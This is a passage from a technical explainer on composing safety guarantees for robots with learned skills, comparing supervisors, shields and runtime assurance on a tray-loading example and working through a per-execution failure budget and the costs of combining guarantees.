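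Testing can cover skills that are too complex to verify. Vin and colleagues combine it with proofs and assumptions about individual components. In their emergency-braking example, a small filter applies the brakes when the car ahead seems too close, and they used a proof assistant to prove that the filter meets its contract. The sensor makers' guarantees covered 35% of the driving conditions, so the team could spend all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. They established that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with at least 91.55% when they tested the whole car for the same time.

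Their second example is a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind, using two position estimators. Proofs about the drone's software, combined with assumed guarantees for its sensors and its response to commands, covered 53% of the conditions. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the proofs in a few minutes, and the proof assistant checked them. Eight hours of simulation then gave a lower bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing the whole drone. These percentages describe the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

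### Safety by invariance, progress by refinement

A filter can also interfere with the layer above it. Suppose a planner predicts how far an arm will move in the next second. If a filter slows the arm, the prediction is wrong, and the planner's proof of progress may no longer apply.

*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) gives the layers different obligations for safety and progress. A low-level controller runs continuously, while a planner sends it a new target every $T_s$ seconds. The controller keeps the system inside an invariant set under any disturbance within the assumed bound, whatever target the planner sends, so motion safety doesn't depend on the planner.

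Progress depends on both layers:

- The planner changes its target by no more than the controller can handle in one interval.
- The controller gets close enough to the target to keep the planner's prediction error within a stated limit.
- The interval $T_s$ is at least as long as the controller needs to settle.

In this framework, "refinement" means that one layer's guarantee implies the other's assumption. If the planner's method converges despite small prediction errors and always finds a valid target, the system eventually gets within a fixed tolerance of the goal and stays there. If the planner can't find a valid target, it repeats the last one. The system then stays safe, but progress may stop until the planner finds a new one.

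Takayama and colleagues avoid the problem with command filters by adjusting the target. A reference governor moves the target gradually toward the planner's choice and freezes it when the safety margin reaches zero. The tracking controller below it doesn't change, so its proof remains valid. They tested the design on a simulated battery and supercapacitor with five state variables, so its performance on robots is still unknown.

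The division is useful for the tray because the low-level controller can prevent a collision whatever skill the policy chooses. But unless the controller's model includes the parts, preventing two parts from ending up on the tray requires the supervisor and a correct report of whether the tray is empty.

### What each layer can do

| | Supervisor | Shield | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can refuse or change | skill starts; some designs can force a stop | individual actions, or whole skills in some designs | motor commands |
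| Model it needs | skills, their outcomes and relevant events | effects of each action, sometimes with probabilities | robot motion, disturbance limits and a backup controller |
| What a designer can prove | every permitted order is safe, if the contracts and reports are correct | the system stays safe or within a risk limit, if the model is correct | the robot stays recoverable, if the motion model and sensor data are correct |
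| Progress | finishing remains possible | usually no guarantee | usually no guarantee; some designs limit the number of recoveries |

These are the usual designs, and they can overlap. For example, a runtime monitor that checks every control step may serve the same purpose as a shield.

The differences are easier to see when the same failures happen to all three:

| Failure | Supervisor | Shield | Runtime assurance |
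|---|---|---|---|
| Policy chooses LOAD with a full tray | refuses the start | can block the placement if its model includes the tray | can prevent a collision, but usually can't correct the order |
| UNLOAD misses the part | permits another attempt after a correct report | has nothing unsafe to block | has nothing unsafe to correct |
| UNLOAD drops the part | permits RECOVER if the model includes the drop and the skill | may let the robot wait forever | may stop the arm but can't recover the part without a suitable backup |
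| A hand enters during LOAD | forces a stop if it can and the warning comes in time | blocks moves toward the hand if its model includes it | brakes or moves away if it detects the hand in time |
| A hazard is missing from every model | gives no guarantee | gives no guarantee | gives no guarantee |
| Policy never chooses UNLOAD | keeps the option available | keeps the waiting robot safe | keeps the waiting robot safe |

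Only the supervisor normally accounts for the rest of the job when the part is dropped. Runtime assurance is usually the better choice for the hand because its model includes speed and braking distance.

Some hazards may be missing from every model, such as a thin cable across the arm's path that no sensor detects. Adding layers helps with such a hazard only if one of them has different information. Even a known hazard can get past all three layers if they rely on the same camera and it fails.

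If a policy never chooses UNLOAD, the designer could make the start of UNLOAD a forcible event, so the supervisor can trigger it after the policy has waited too long. UNLOAD must be safe to start from the current state, and forcing it doesn't ensure that the grasp succeeds.

### A budget for failures

The layered proof assumes that every condition always holds. With learned skills and detectors, a designer may only be able to limit how often each condition fails. Suppose each execution has these upper bounds:

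| Failure | Bound per execution | Contribution over 1,000 executions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe motion | 0.001% | 1% |
| Unlisted outcome | 0.01% | 10% |
| Dangerous misreport | 0.01% | 10% |
| Total | 0.021% | 21% |

To derive the total, let $B_i$ be the event that the first failure occurs in execution $i$. If nothing has failed before then, the skill starts from its entry set and the bounds apply. The probability of at least one of the three failures in that execution is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

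$$\Pr(B_i) \le 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.00021.$$

Only one execution can contain the first failure. The probability of any failure in 1,000 executions is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\Pr(B_i) \le 1{,}000 \times 0.00021 = 0.21.$$

If every other condition holds, the robot can cause harm only after one of these failures, so the risk of harm is also at most 21%. It may be much lower, since an unlisted outcome can be harmless.

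As with Neary and colleagues' bound for a sequence of skills, the failures don't have to be independent, but each limit must hold from every state in the entry set and under all conditions the contract allows.

Vin and colleagues use the same inequality to combine contracts. If two contracts hold with probability at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1+p_2-1$. But their method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, because it multiplies the confidence levels. Ten skills with three bounds each need thirty pieces of evidence. If each has 99.9% confidence, the designer can be about 97% confident that all thirty bounds are correct.

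A 21% limit is too high for most workplaces. If each skill takes 20 seconds, 1,000 executions take only about five and a half hours. After about 4,800 executions, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no information.

The budget also helps the designer decide what to improve. Eliminating unsafe motion would lower the total only from 21% to 20%, while making unlisted outcomes and dangerous misreports ten times rarer would lower it to 3%. For UNLOAD, if 5% of attempts miss, the detector can mistake at most 0.2% of misses for successes to keep dangerous misreports within 0.01% of attempts. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 1,500 test misses with no such mistake.

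### The cost of combining guarantees

More checks also cause more false stops. If a monitor needlessly stops 1% of skill executions, nearly 10% of ten-skill tasks will have at least one interruption. Any extra skill the robot needs to return the arm to a familiar position after a stop must have its own contract.

Safety margins can accumulate between layers. Suppose LOAD always puts the part within 1.2 cm of the tray's centre, but verification can establish only a 2 cm limit. UNLOAD can handle parts within 1.5 cm of the centre, which includes every part LOAD places. But the supervisor can rely only on the 2 cm limit, so it has to refuse UNLOAD. A tighter proof or an extra position sensor would solve the problem without retraining either skill.

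An entry set can be very narrow. For the verified racing car, Ivanov and colleagues' algorithm computed an entry region 8 cm across on a track 1.5 metres wide, with headings spanning about a third of a degree. Takayama and colleagues likewise found their timing condition stricter than necessary in the battery example. The proof is still valid when a condition is this strict, but the condition may exclude many states in which the system would work well.

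Retraining a skill can invalidate its contract, and the work needed to restore it depends on how the designer established it. Harapanahalli and colleagues' method could train and certify a new controller for their drone in about 11 minutes, while repeating the racing car's verification could take weeks. With Daggitt and colleagues' approach, the solver has to check the new network against $\psi$, but the proof about the rest of the system remains valid. A run-time filter's safety proof also remains valid after retraining if the filter doesn't depend on the network, although the designer still has to retest the skill's duration and outcomes.

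If the retrained skill meets its old contract, the supervisor needs no change. If LOAD becomes faster but sometimes leaves a part on the tray's edge, the designer has to add that outcome to the model and run the synthesis algorithm again. There may then be no safe, nonblocking supervisor unless the robot has another skill for moving the part back.
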